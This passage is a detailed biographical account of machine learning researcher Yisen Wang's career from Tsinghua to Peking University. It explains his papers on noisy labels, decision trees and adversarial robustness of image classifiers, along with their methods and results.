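# Yisen Wang: a career from doctoral study at Tsinghua to Peking University

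## Doctoral study at Tsinghua and first papers with Xia, Bailey and Ma (to 2018)

Yisen Wang (王奕森) is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at Peking University. The university's staff profile, *Yisen Wang*, lists Wang's main interests as self-supervised learning theory (how models learn useful features from unlabelled data), trustworthy machine learning and graph learning. During the doctorate, Wang worked on training neural networks when some of the training labels are wrong and on recognising inputs that an attacker has tampered with.

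A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every class. The numbers in the earlier layers are called the input's features, and after training, inputs of the same class tend to have similar features. Training adjusts the network's parameters using labelled examples to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the labelled class. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

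A noisy label is a wrong label on a training example, such as a dog photo marked "cat". Large networks can memorise these mistakes, which makes them less accurate on new images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In images, the change is often too small for a person to see.

Wang received a doctorate in 2018 from the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to *Yisen Wang* (2020), an older Peking University faculty page. The page gives no starting year, but the Tsinghua student address on Wang's early papers contains the number 14, which probably stands for 2014. Wang mentions two visits abroad in *Yisen Wang*, a short autobiography on the site of a Peking University laboratory. Le Song and Hongyuan Zha hosted the visit to Georgia Tech in the United States, and James Bailey hosted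 the one to the University of Melbourne.

Shu-Tao Xia, a machine learning researcher in the same Tsinghua department, co-wrote papers with Wang from at least 2015. Bailey, a professor at Melbourne, and Xingjun Ma, a machine learning researcher there, became co-authors when Wang turned to neural networks. They continued to work with Wang for years, and both co-wrote six of the seven papers that Peking University selected as representative of Wang's work.

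### Decision trees and random forests

Wang's first papers with Xia, none of which involved neural networks, include *Unifying the Split Criteria of Decision Trees Using Tsallis Entropy* (Wang, Song and Xia, 2015), on how an algorithm should choose the tests in a decision tree. (Song is Chaobing Song of Tsinghua, not Le Song.) A decision tree classifies an example through a series of simple tests on its attributes. At each step, the algorithm tries every attribute and cutting point, and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A group is pure when all its members share a class.

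The classical algorithms differ in how they measure impurity. If p stands for the share of each class in a group, ID3 uses Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, and CART uses the Gini index, 1 − Σ p². C4.5 uses Gain Ratio, a normalised form of entropy. Wang and colleagues showed that one formula from statistical physics, Tsallis entropy, covers all of them:

S_q = (1 − Σ p^q) / (q − 1)

Setting q = 2 gives the Gini index. As q approaches 1, the formula turns into Shannon entropy, and normalising that case gives Gain Ratio. Any other value of q gives a new criterion, so q becomes a parameter to tune for each dataset.

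Wang and his two co-authors tested this on eleven public datasets, choosing q on the training portion and testing on the remaining 30%. Accuracy rose by 4% on average. The best value was q = 2.6 on a dataset of glass samples, while the choice hardly mattered on one about cars. Some gain is to be expected, since the older criteria are special cases of the new one and tuning can fall back on them. Still, the method adds only one parameter, and the trees remain as easy to read as before. They had no way to predict q from the data, and noticed only a loose tendency for smaller values to work better on datasets with more classes. In 2016 the three published another paper on the method at a neural networks conference, and *Learning accurate and interpretable tree-based models* (2024) cites it.

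Wang and Xia then moved from single trees to random forests, in which many trees vote. Forests work well in practice, but theorists had trouble proving that they are consistent, meaning that the result converges to the optimum as the sample grows (*Multinomial Random Forest*, 2019). Proofs existed for simplified forests. In 2016, Wang, Xia and three co-authors proposed "Bernoulli random forests", designed to be provably consistent without giving up practical accuracy. A journal version followed in 2017. Another 2017 paper with Xia dealt with predicting whether a link in a network is positive or negative.

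### Labels from outside the known classes

Research on noisy labels had mostly assumed that a mislabelled image belongs to one of the other classes in the dataset. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) dropped that assumption. Wang wrote it with Xia from Tsinghua and the hosts of both his visits, with Weiyang Liu, Zha and Le Song from Georgia Tech and Ma and Bailey from Melbourne. He listed Tsinghua as his first affiliation and Georgia Tech as his second.

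Suppose someone builds a dataset with two classes, jasmine and cat, by typing the two words into an image search engine. A few cats end up labeled "jasmine". Wang and colleagues call these closed-set noisy labels, because the true class is one of the two in the dataset. The search also returns a cartoon character and a zoo map, which are neither jasmine nor cat. Any label they get from the dataset is wrong, and is called an open-set noisy label. Earlier methods try to infer the true label, or adjust the loss using an assumed pattern of confusion between classes. That cannot work for the zoo map, because "cat" and "jasmine" are both wrong.

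The proposed method looks for images that do not fit in with the rest of their class, and leaves the labels unchanged. Every ten epochs, it takes the features from just before the final probabilities and computes each image's local outlier factor, an existing measure that compares the density of points around an image with the density around its nearest neighbours. An image in a sparse area whose neighbours are in dense ones gets a high score. The method adds up the scores from each round, so that one unusual round does not determine the result, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Wang and his co-authors treat this number as the probability that an image is an outlier, and count anything above 0.5 as suspect.

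A Siamese network then uses this sorting to reshape the features. It consists of two copies of the classifier with shared parameters, each of which processes one image of a pair. Let D be the distance between the two sets of features. For two clean images of the same class, the loss is ½D², so training pulls them together. For images of different classes, or for a clean image and a suspect one, it is ½ max(0, α − D), which pushes them apart until they are at least α from each other. Two suspect images are never paired, because there is no way to know whether, for example, a zoo map and a cartoon belong together. Separating the suspect images from the clean ones makes the next round of outlier scoring easier, so the two steps are repeated in a loop.

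The remaining part, reweighting, counts clean images fully in the ordinary classification loss and gives each suspect image a weight of one minus its outlier probability. It keeps suspect images, although discarding them would be simpler, because the detector makes mistakes, especially early on, and a network often learns most from correctly labelled images that look unusual.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The authors replaced 40% of the training images but kept the labels, so a photographed house number might be labelled "airplane". Some replacements came from other datasets, and the rest were CIFAR-10 images damaged beyond recognition. They left the test images unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its third column shows the best of four earlier methods for noisy labels.

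| Replacement images | Plain cross-entropy | Best earlier method | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday objects) | 62.92 | 64.58 | 79.28 |
| ImageNet, shrunk | 58.63 | 67.53 | 79.38 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.44 | 56.93 | 77.73 |
| Random noise added | 61.96 | 72.70 | 80.37 |
| 75% of the image blacked or whited out | 57.40 | 64.25 | 74.48 |
| Resolution cut to 4×4 | 56.93 | 63.60 | 77.30 |

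The same network reaches 84.85% when all its training data are clean, so the method recovers most of the lost accuracy. The clearest case is the house numbers, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. With them, the earlier methods barely improved on plain training. The authors suspect that those methods did better with ImageNet pictures because some of the pictures look like CIFAR-10 classes and so behave like closed-set noise.

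The advantage mostly disappears with real closed-set noise. With 20% of the labels wrong in this way, Wang and colleagues reached 81.36%, against 80.15% for the best earlier method. With 40% wrong, they were slightly behind it, at 78.15% against 78.69%. Gaps that small may not mean much. The paper reports its CIFAR-100 result as 79.28% in one place and 79.77% in another, for what look like identical settings, so half a point is within the ordinary variation between runs. The open-set margins, between about 8 and 21 points, are far larger.

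Wang and his coauthors also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With CIFAR-100 images as the noise, running the detection only once lowered accuracy from 79.28% to 70.31%. Dropping the paired network and deleting the suspect images gave 68.40%. Setting the weight of suspect images to zero lowered accuracy by only about three points, so most of the benefit comes from the loop between detection and separation.

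Swapping images at random may be too artificial a test, so Wang and his co-authors also trained on about 1.2 million uncleaned results from Google image search. They then froze the learned features and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 67.90%, against 63.94% for the best earlier method. This gain of about four percentage points is much smaller than the gains in the table. The method also requires most of the images under a label to be correct, because an outlier score can only pick out a minority. The highest noise rate they tried was 50%.

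### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two other papers from 2018, both with Ma and Bailey, rest on a single geometric measure. Local intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of directions in which data vary around a given point. Imagine a ball around the point and double its radius. If the data lie along a line, the ball now holds twice as many points, and if they lie on a flat surface it holds four times as many. In general the count grows as the radius to the power of the dimension, so the dimension follows from the growth:

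dimension = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the volumes, or in practice the counts, at radii r₁ and r₂. Michael Houle of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a co-author of both papers, had turned this into a definition for probability distributions. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r, the measure is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. An estimate needs only the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. When most of the neighbours sit near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, the dimension is high.

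*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied the measure to adversarial examples. Ma was the first of nine authors, Wang the third and Bailey the last. The team reasoned that natural images fill only a thin sheet within the huge space of possible pixel values. An attacker, who can alter every pixel, will usually move an image off the sheet into a region where its neighbours come from several sheets, which should raise the estimated dimension. The estimates did rise, and the team trained a simple detector on those from every layer of a network. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Against the strongest attack of the time, it scored 98.94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.77% for the best rival detector. Against the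 simplest attack, it scored only 82.38%.

Ma and colleagues also tested their detector against an attack designed to keep the dimension low. The attack failed at least 95.7% of the time, even against a weakened version of the detector that looked at a single layer. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the measure is ineffective when the attacker builds the adversarial examples on a different network, which is common in practice because attackers often cannot see the model they want to fool. This counts against the general idea that adversarial regions have a high dimension, as well as against the detector, which Ma and colleagues had offered only as a proof of concept.

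The other paper, *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), returned to the problem of noisy labels. Ma and Wang were equal first authors, and Xia and Bailey were among the co-authors. They tracked the average dimension of a network's features during training. With clean labels, the dimension fell and then levelled off. With 40% of the labels wrong, it fell at first and then rose, and accuracy on test images dropped as it rose. They explained this as the network first learning the real pattern and later beginning to memorise the errors. In their account, the features of a cat labelled "airplane" gradually move in among those of the airplanes, where they do not fit, and this raises the dimension of the space around them.

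Their training method watches for the turn. When the dimension in one epoch exceeds the average of the preceding epochs by more than two standard deviations, the method goes back one epoch and from then on trains on a blend of the given label y and the network's own prediction ŷ:

y* = αy + (1 − α)ŷ, with α = exp(−λ · current dimension / lowest dimension so far)

λ is the fraction of training already completed. The formula depends more on λ than the method's name suggests. At the end of training, α is 0.37 if the dimension is back at its lowest level and 0.30 if it is a fifth higher, so most of the shift towards the network's own predictions comes from the increase in λ. The dimension mainly determines when the shift begins.

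On CIFAR-10 with 40% noisy labels, Ma and colleagues reached 83.36% accuracy, compared with 73.51% for plain cross-entropy. The best competing method reached 82.84%. The gap was much wider on house numbers with 60% noise, at 80.92% against 62.57%. All these tests used closed-set noise, where every image belongs to one of the classes. The method depends on this, because a network's own prediction cannot be the right label for an image outside those classes. Wang, Ma and Bailey returned to noisy labels in 2019 with a modified loss, symmetric cross entropy. More recently, *CoLafier* (2024) used dimensionality to clean up noisy labels.

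### Honours

Wang received a Baidu Scholarship in 2017 and a nomination for the ACM China doctoral dissertation award in 2019. Both dates come from the speaker biography in VALSE's *20210616-16 总第242期 鲁棒机器学习方法与进展* (2021), the notice for an online seminar on robust machine learning that Wang chaired. The Chinese internet company Baidu gives the scholarship to students in artificial intelligence. NUIST's *自动化•自慧讲堂(2020年第9期)* (2020), a university notice for a talk by Wang, gives the number of recipients as ten worldwide. Ji likewise reports ten winners from China and abroad in the eighth round, in *Qin Libo, Ph.D. student of Computing Department, won the 8th Baidu Scholarship*.

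The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, first gave the dissertation award in October 2014, to two researchers, according to XJTU's *The paper of a doctoral student* (2014). Wang received a nomination rather than the prize itself, one of five nationwide according to NUIST.

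## JD.com and the work on adversarial training (2018 to 2020)

After the doctorate, Wang joined JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer with its own AI research institute. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists JD.com as Wang's affiliation. The stay was short. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead, and its acknowledgements say that some of the experiments ran on JD's AI platform while Wang was at JD.com. Neither paper gives a job title. Wang's 2020 Peking University faculty page omits both JD.com and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and lists only the doctorate before the assistant professorship.

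While at JD.com, Wang gained new co-authors. Jinfeng Yi, also at the company, worked with Wang on three papers, two about adversarial training and one about noisy labels. Bowen Zhou co-wrote the first of the three. Zhou was founding dean of the JD AI Research Institute and a senior vice president of the group, and worked there from 2017 to 2021 after fourteen years at IBM, according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*. Zhou now directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*. Quanquan Gu of the University of California, Los Angeles, co-wrote both papers on adversarial training. *Quanquan Gu* lists nonconvex optimization among Gu's research interests. This is the search for the best value of a function that may have many peaks and valleys, and adversarial training is one such problem. Ma and Bailey remained co-authors throughout.

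### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, so that it learns to resist them. Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the standard version in 2018 as a min-max problem:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖xᵢ − xᵢ⁰‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, xᵢ⁰ for an original image, xᵢ for the altered one and yᵢ for the label. The condition under the max lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and an outer step, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

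Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a large network, so attacks use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value up or down by ε, according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original. PGD-20, which takes 20 steps, is stronger than FGSM but slower, since each step needs another gradient.

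### Attack strength during training

People who trained networks this way had no good measure of how close an attack had come to the worst case. Wang and colleagues proposed one, which they adapted from a quantity in optimisation theory called the Frank–Wolfe gap:

c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, g⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss at the altered input x, and x₀ is the original. The first term adds up the absolute values in g and multiplies the sum by ε. This is the most that any permitted change could add to the loss if the gradient stayed the same. The second term is what the present change adds on the same assumption, so c is the part that the attack has missed.

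When ε = 0.1 and an input with two values has gradient g = (2, −1), an attacker can gain at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The change (0.1, 0) gains 0.2, which is 0.1 short of the maximum, so c = 0.1. The change (0.1, −0.1) gains the full 0.3, so c = 0 and this is the worst case. In a real network the gradient shifts as the input moves, so c = 0 shows only that the attack has reached a point where following the gradient gives no further gain. A different change within the permitted region may still gain more.

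The measure tracked attack strength. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images, sorted the results into 20 groups by c, and found that accuracy fell steadily as c approached zero. They also trained networks with PGD steps of different sizes, from ε down to ε/8. The most robust networks were those whose training examples had c concentrated near zero, although the distribution of the loss was almost the same in every run.

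More surprisingly, PGD reached low values of c much more easily at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. The low values alone do not establish this. Since c grows with the size of the gradient, a network whose loss barely responds to its input will have a low c under almost any attack. But the team also tested the idea directly by replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The resulting network was more robust than one trained on PGD from the start. They suggested that very hard examples may hinder a network while it is still learning basic features.

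They built a training schedule on this finding. At epoch t, the attack on each image stops as soon as c falls to

c_t = max(c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0)

or after ten steps, whichever comes first. On CIFAR-10 they set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100. The threshold is therefore 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs, when every image gets the full attack. An earlier method by Cai and colleagues (2018), curriculum adversarial training, had also strengthened the attack over time, but by adding steps. Wang and colleagues objected that the number of steps is a poor guide to strength, because with the same number some images end up with a high c and others with a low one.

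The table shows the percentage accuracy of WideResNet, a large network, on CIFAR-10. In every attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters. The last column shows accuracy under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which was among the strongest at the time.

| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
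| Curriculum (more steps over time) | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Wang and colleagues' schedule | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The gain over standard adversarial training shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 7.4 points to 2.9 and then to 0.5. The smallest gain matters most because an attacker can choose the strongest attack available. All three methods gain robustness but lose accuracy on unaltered images, where the same WideResNet reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the methods hardly differed.

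Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem. If the attacks keep c below some value δ, training approaches a point where the parameters stop improving, up to an error proportional to δ. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the permitted region, meaning it has a single, clearly curved peak there. But the paper describes the inner problem as typically nonconcave, so the theorem is a reason to expect the schedule to work, not a guarantee for real networks. Jiaojiao Fan pointed out a bug in the original proof, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) posted a corrected version under the same title.

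### Misclassified examples

The next paper was about the outer step. The usual definition of an adversarial example starts from an input that the model classifies correctly. But during training the network misclassifies some of the original images, and standard adversarial training attacks those too and treats them like the rest. Wang and colleagues asked whether the two groups matter equally. Difan Zou, then one of Gu's doctoral students, was joint first author with Wang.

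Wang and his co-authors started with a small experiment. An adversarially trained network still misclassified 13% of its CIFAR-10 training images. They set these images aside, picked an equally large set that the network classified correctly, and retrained the network several times with one set or the other handled differently.

- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked made the final network far less robust. Leaving the correctly classified ones unattacked made little difference.
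- Attacking the misclassified images with the weak FGSM worked about as well as PGD. For the correctly classified images, the weaker attack did some harm.
- Adding a loss term that penalises the network when its prediction changes under attack helped in both groups, but clearly more for the misclassified images.

For images that the network already gets wrong, then, the loss matters more than the strength of the attack. The method that came out of this is called MART, for misclassification aware adversarial training. Let p be the network's probabilities for the original image and p̂ those for the attacked one. The loss for an image with label y is

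BCE(p̂, y) + λ · KL(p‖p̂) · (1 − p_y)

The middle factor, KL(p‖p̂) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / p̂_k), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the attack leaves the prediction unchanged and grows as the two predictions move apart. The last factor weights this divergence. An image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, while one at 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. A strict split into right and wrong would be harder to train with, because the weight would jump whenever a prediction switched between right and wrong. The constant λ, which Wang and colleagues set to 5 or 6, balances the two parts.

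BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy:

BCE(p̂, y) = −ln p̂_y − ln(1 − highest probability of any wrong class)

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises a high probability on the most likely wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the most likely wrong class has 0.4, the loss is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20. If the most likely wrong class has only 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. Cross-entropy alone gives 0.69 in both cases, although the first image is much easier to push over the decision boundary.

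The main competing method was TRADES, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019. It uses the same divergence but gives every image the same weight, and applies cross-entropy to the original images instead of the attacked ones. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with a WideResNet and an attacker who knows the parameters. "Best" is the most robust epoch and "last" is the final one.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | Carlini–Wagner, best | Carlini–Wagner, last |
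|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| Wang and colleagues' 2019 schedule | 84.51 | 55.03 | 51.70 | 51.34 | 49.27 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

Against PGD-20, MART beat TRADES by 4.2 points at the last epoch but by 2.2 at the best epoch. About half of the last-epoch advantage therefore comes from losing less robustness late in training, and stopping TRADES early could recover much of that loss. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, MART's lead varied less, at 2.6 points for the best epoch and 3.4 for the last. Unlike the 2019 schedule, MART did not lose most of its advantage against this attack.

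It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the idea in the title. The boosted cross-entropy does not depend on which images the network gets wrong, yet robustness dropped substantially when Wang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy. Removing the weight 1 − p_y also reduced robustness. Both parts therefore contribute, but the comparison with TRADES does not separate their effects.

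The baseline, standard adversarial training of a WideResNet, also scored differently in the two papers, with 45.8% against PGD-20 in the 2019 paper and between 49.31% and 52.68% in the 2020 one. That difference is larger than the 2.9 points gained from the schedule, even though it involved no new method. Routine settings, such as how strongly training penalises large parameters, can change robustness by several points, so the scores are best compared within one table. They show only how the methods did against the attacks of the time, and later attacks can lower them but not raise them.

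Some defences commonly get misleading scores by making the gradient useless to the attacker, so that gradient-based attacks fail while the network stays vulnerable. Wang and colleagues checked MART for this problem with an attack that needs no gradients. It did no better than PGD, which suggests that the robustness was real. They also added 500,000 unlabelled images and used another network to give them provisional labels. MART then reached 65.04% accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 63.10% for the best rival using the same images. The rival was more accurate on unaltered images, with 89.70% compared with MART's 86.30%.

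Later researchers used MART as a point of comparison. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which Wang wrote with Dongxian Wu and Xia, counts it among the leading methods. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) groups it with other methods that treat training examples unequally. In October 2025, Shin (2025) presented the MART paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, at a Yonsei University seminar.

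Wang also studied how to attack neural networks. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that skip connections, which carry data past some of a network's layers, make it easier to build adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

### Symmetric cross entropy

Wang continued to work on noisy labels. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which lists Wang's affiliation as "JD AI", looked at how the damage from wrong labels is spread across classes. It dealt only with closed-set noise, unlike the 2018 open-set paper.

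Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and found that memorising wrong labels, the usual explanation for poor accuracy, was only part of the problem. The network also never learned the hardest class properly. Accuracy on that class (class 3, cats in the dataset's usual order) ended at only about 60%. On an easy class it ended above 90%, despite dropping slightly in the second half of training as memorisation set in. Images in a hard class look like those in other classes, so the network spreads its probability among several classes, and wrong labels blur the boundaries further. Even for correctly labelled images in the hardest class, the average probability of the right answer was only about 0.5.

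Cross-entropy is −Σ q_k ln p_k, where q puts all its weight on the given label and p is the network's prediction. When labels are unreliable, the prediction may be closer to the truth than the label is. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second term with the two swapped, −Σ p_k ln q_k. Since q is zero for every class except the labelled one, this term would contain the logarithm of zero, which they replaced with a constant A, usually −4. The reversed term then reduces to

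reverse cross-entropy = −A(1 − p_y) = 4(1 − p_y)

and the full loss is α times cross-entropy plus β times this term.

If an image of a dog is wrongly labelled "cat", a good network gives "cat" a very low probability, and cross-entropy penalises the network for this even though it is correct. The loss is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001. The reversed term never exceeds 4. Its gradient towards the given label is proportional to p_y(1 − p_y), which almost vanishes when the network is confident that the label is wrong. The gradient is greatest at a probability of 0.5, where the correctly labelled images of the hardest class had got stuck.

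The tolerance to noise has a short proof. For any image, the reversed term added up over all K possible labels gives the same total, −A(K − 1), whatever the network predicts. If a share η of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, the expected loss is

noisy loss = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean loss − Aη

With ten classes and 40% noise, this is 0.56 times the clean loss plus 1.6. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which network has the lowest loss, so the same network is best under noisy and clean labels as long as η is below 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes. The proof applies only to the reversed term and does not cover how quickly training finds that network. Training with the reversed term alone was slow, so the loss also had to include ordinary cross-entropy.

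The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs. Wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes. The "best earlier method" is the strongest of five earlier methods.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Plain cross-entropy | Best earlier method | Symmetric cross entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 78.70 | 82.42 | 85.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 66.62 | 75.20 | 80.07 |
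| CIFAR-10, 80% | 34.80 | 47.10 | 53.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 50.82 | 53.25 | 53.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 25.39 | 36.16 | 41.47 |

In the 40% test on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the weakest class rose to about 75%. The method did less well when mistakes followed a pattern, such as trucks labelled as cars. At 40% noise of this kind, it reached 80.64%, while a method called Forward reached 85.73% with the unusual advantage of using the true rates at which each class was confused with another. On a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, where about 38% of the labels were wrong, symmetric cross entropy scored 71.02%, Forward 69.84% and plain cross-entropy 68.80%.

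The 2018 dimensionality-driven training, one of the five earlier methods, had clearly beaten plain cross-entropy at 40% noise on CIFAR-10, but in the 2019 comparison it scored 76.80% against cross-entropy's 78.70%. The result probably reversed because the method depended heavily on the network and the training settings. A rival's careless rerun cannot explain it, since Ma and Wang led both papers. Symmetric cross entropy is simpler to add to an existing program, but it also needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.1 and β was 1, while on CIFAR-100 they were 6 and 0.1, which made ordinary cross-entropy the dominant part of the loss.

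In June 2020, with Wang's address still at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, returned to the weak point. They called symmetric cross entropy only "partially robust", since the proof does not cover its ordinary half. Their remedy was to divide a loss by its total over all possible labels:

normalised loss = loss for the given label / sum of the losses for every label

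The normalised losses for an image add up to 1, so the same proof applies, and normalising any loss makes it tolerant to noise. But tolerance alone did not produce accurate networks. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong, normalised cross-entropy did worse than the ordinary version, and the reversed term by itself failed to converge. The team therefore combined two noise-tolerant losses, one that only raises the probability of the labelled class and one that also lowers the probabilities of the others. This keeps the two-part design of symmetric cross entropy but replaces the half that was sensitive to wrong labels.

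## Appointment at Peking University and the research group (2020 to 2023)

Wang moved to Peking University in 2020, probably between June, when a paper still listed Wang at Shanghai Jiao Tong, and mid-September. Wang's faculty page is dated 14 September 2020, but it also lists a paper for a conference held that December, so someone may have edited it later. By 6 November, when NUIST announced its talk, Wang was an assistant professor with the right to supervise doctoral students.

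The Chinese title on the faculty page, 研究员/助理教授, means "researcher/assistant professor". "Researcher" can mislead because it is equivalent to full professor in the older Chinese ranks. Wang's page on the laboratory site lists the post as a tenure-track assistant professorship. Such a post runs for a fixed number of years, and before it ends the university reviews the holder's work and either grants a permanent position or lets the contract lapse.

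The early pages list Wang in the School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science, but the university's current Chinese profile of Wang is on a different school's site because of a reorganisation. The university founded an Information Science Center in 1985 and built on it to create a Department of Intelligence Science in 2002 (Peking University, 2021). Wang's faculty page lists the centre, and the laboratory page lists a "Department of Machine Intelligence", apparently another English name for the Department of Intelligence Science. On 18 December 2021 the university inaugurated the School of Intelligence Science and Technology, which took in the department and two research institutes, according to Peking University's *College Profile*. Wang's post seems to have moved with the department. Peking University (2022) called the new school the School of Artificial Intelligence when reporting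 the same ceremony.

### ZERO Lab and the students

Wang is also a faculty member of ZERO Lab, the Peking University laboratory led by Zhouchen Lin. Lin works on machine learning and computer vision, is vice dean of the school, and has written more than 390 papers, according to ICNP's *Zhouchen Lin* (2026), a conference biography. Lin and Wang co-wrote papers and co-supervised at least one student.

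That student was Yifei Wang, a mathematician who had started a doctorate at Peking University in 2019, before Yisen Wang arrived. The biography *Yifei Wang* on the laboratory's site lists the student's interests as self-supervised learning, adversarial robustness and probabilistic modelling. Lin, Yisen Wang and Jiansheng Yang of the mathematics school jointly supervised the doctorate. Yifei Wang finished in 2023 and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that December as a postdoctoral researcher with Stefanie Jegelka.

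Qi Zhang is more clearly Wang's own student. Zhang came from Sun Yat-sen University, began a doctorate under Wang in September 2022 and expects to graduate in 2027. Zhang works mainly on self-supervised learning and on interpreting what models have learned. Zhang had already worked with Wang on a paper at a spring 2022 conference, as joint first author.

Dongxian Wu earned a doctorate at Tsinghua with Xia and Wang as joint advisors, then became a postdoctoral researcher with Masashi Sugiyama at the University of Tokyo, according to Wu in *Dongxian WU*. Wu studied adversarial learning and data security, and was never a student at Peking University.

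Undergraduates also worked with Wang. Zeming Wei, a mathematics student at Peking University until 2025, was first author of a 2023 paper with Wang on adversarial training. Its method adapts the training settings to each class, because a network can end up much less robust on some classes than on others. Wei lists Wang among several "Advisors & Senior Co-authors", so Wang may have been an advisor or only a senior co-author. Another undergraduate, Jingtong Su, recalls in *Jingtong Su 苏敬童* doing research with Wang and with Jason D. Lee before starting a doctorate at New York University.

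### Adversarial weight perturbation

Networks learn to resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the 2020 paper by Wu, Xia and Wang, gives an example from CIFAR-10. After 200 epochs of standard adversarial training, a fairly small network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. The gap of 41 points compares with one of less than 10 points for unaltered images in ordinary training.

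Wu, Xia and Wang looked for the cause in how the loss responds to small changes in the network's weights. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. Training moves the weights toward a low point, which may lie in a narrow ravine or a broad valley. If the loss rises as 100d² with the distance d from the bottom of the ravine, and as d² in the valley, a shift of 0.1 adds 1 to the loss in the ravine and 0.01 in the valley. Test images produce a slightly different landscape from training images, so a network at the bottom of a ravine for the training images may be well up its side for the test images, while the same shift in a valley would raise the loss only a little.

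Other researchers had linked flat landscapes to small gaps in ordinary training, but two attempts to find the link in adversarial training had failed. Wu and colleagues attributed this to how those studies measured the loss. The studies had generated adversarial examples once, for the original network, and reused them after shifting the weights. Those examples were weaker against the shifted network, so the measured loss was too low. Wu and colleagues generated new examples after every shift and found the link. The landscape stayed flat and the gap small until epoch 103, when robustness on test images peaked. After that, the landscape grew sharper as the gap widened. TRADES and MART, the two methods compared in the previous year's work, both gave flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than standard adversarial training.

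Stopping standard training early gave the flattest landscape but not the best test robustness, because the network had by then reached only about 60% accuracy on attacked training images. A useful method therefore has to train for longer while keeping the landscape flat.

The proposed method therefore attacks the weights as well as the images:

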